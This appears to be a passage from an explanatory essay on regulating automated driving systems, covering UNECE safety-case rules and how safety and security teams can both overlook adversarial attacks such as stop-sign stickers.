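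The rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This approach suits unknown scenarios, because officials can't write a pass-or-fail test for an object that nobody has thought of. But the result then depends on how well officials can judge the manufacturer's argument. For example, they would need to check whether a claimed joint miss rate of 0.01% was measured in joint tests or calculated by multiplying two separate rates.

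According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft required an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would brake for a kangaroo even if they had never seen one, and would usually read a stop sign correctly despite a few stickers. Taken literally, the requirement covers both outlier classes and attacks that fool only machines.

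The details of the fallback changed late in the process. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal in May to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase puts more emphasis on the situation the car ends up in, which matters if it stops in a motorway lane. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in September officials were still revising a guide to interpreting the rules.

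### Between safety and security

A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign can fall outside both the safety and security processes. Abrecht and colleagues use such an attack to illustrate ISO 21448, with the adversarial pattern as the triggering condition, but the standard's scope excludes cybersecurity threats. A safety team could therefore leave the sticker to the security team, which might concentrate on the car's computers and communication links and overlook it too.

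Safety research has often divided the subject in the same way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses robustness at length but excludes cybersecurity from its scope. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) develops a framework around aircraft landing that includes both unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks, but as separate topics. Treating them separately is reasonable for choosing detection methods, but it becomes a problem when nobody examines how those methods interact in the finished system.

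The two teams also measure risk differently. Abrecht and colleagues describe the usual safety calculation as multiplying how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are. No known crash has resulted from a sticker, so this calculation would give the attack a low priority. A security team asks how difficult the attack would be, and might give it a high priority because a sticker is cheap and easy to place. Neither measure can replace the other, because an attack can be rare today and still be easy.

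A defence that helps one team can also create work for the other. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training, besides lowering ordinary accuracy, can make a network less robust to some kinds of image corruption. A security team that asks for adversarial training may therefore make the car worse at recognising pedestrians in poor conditions. Conversely, a safety team may specify that the car should stop whenever its monitor raises an alarm, without considering that someone could trigger the alarm deliberately. The teams need to ask whether each fallback is safe when a fault triggers it and what an attacker could gain by triggering it.

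Both teams may also rely on the same sensors. Abrecht and colleagues recommend combining sensors as a remedy for adversarial inputs and for detections that flicker from frame to frame. The safety team can use a joint miss rate measured in ordinary driving, but the security team can learn almost nothing from that rate about an object designed to fool every sensor. The security team needs its own test, in which attackers try to deceive all the sensors at once.

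When a car in use misreads a sign, the cause is often unclear at first. If one team accepts only reports already identified as accidents and the other only those identified as attacks, some reports will reach neither. A manufacturer can avoid this by sending every report to both teams and waiting until they have examined the sign to decide whether someone caused the error deliberately.
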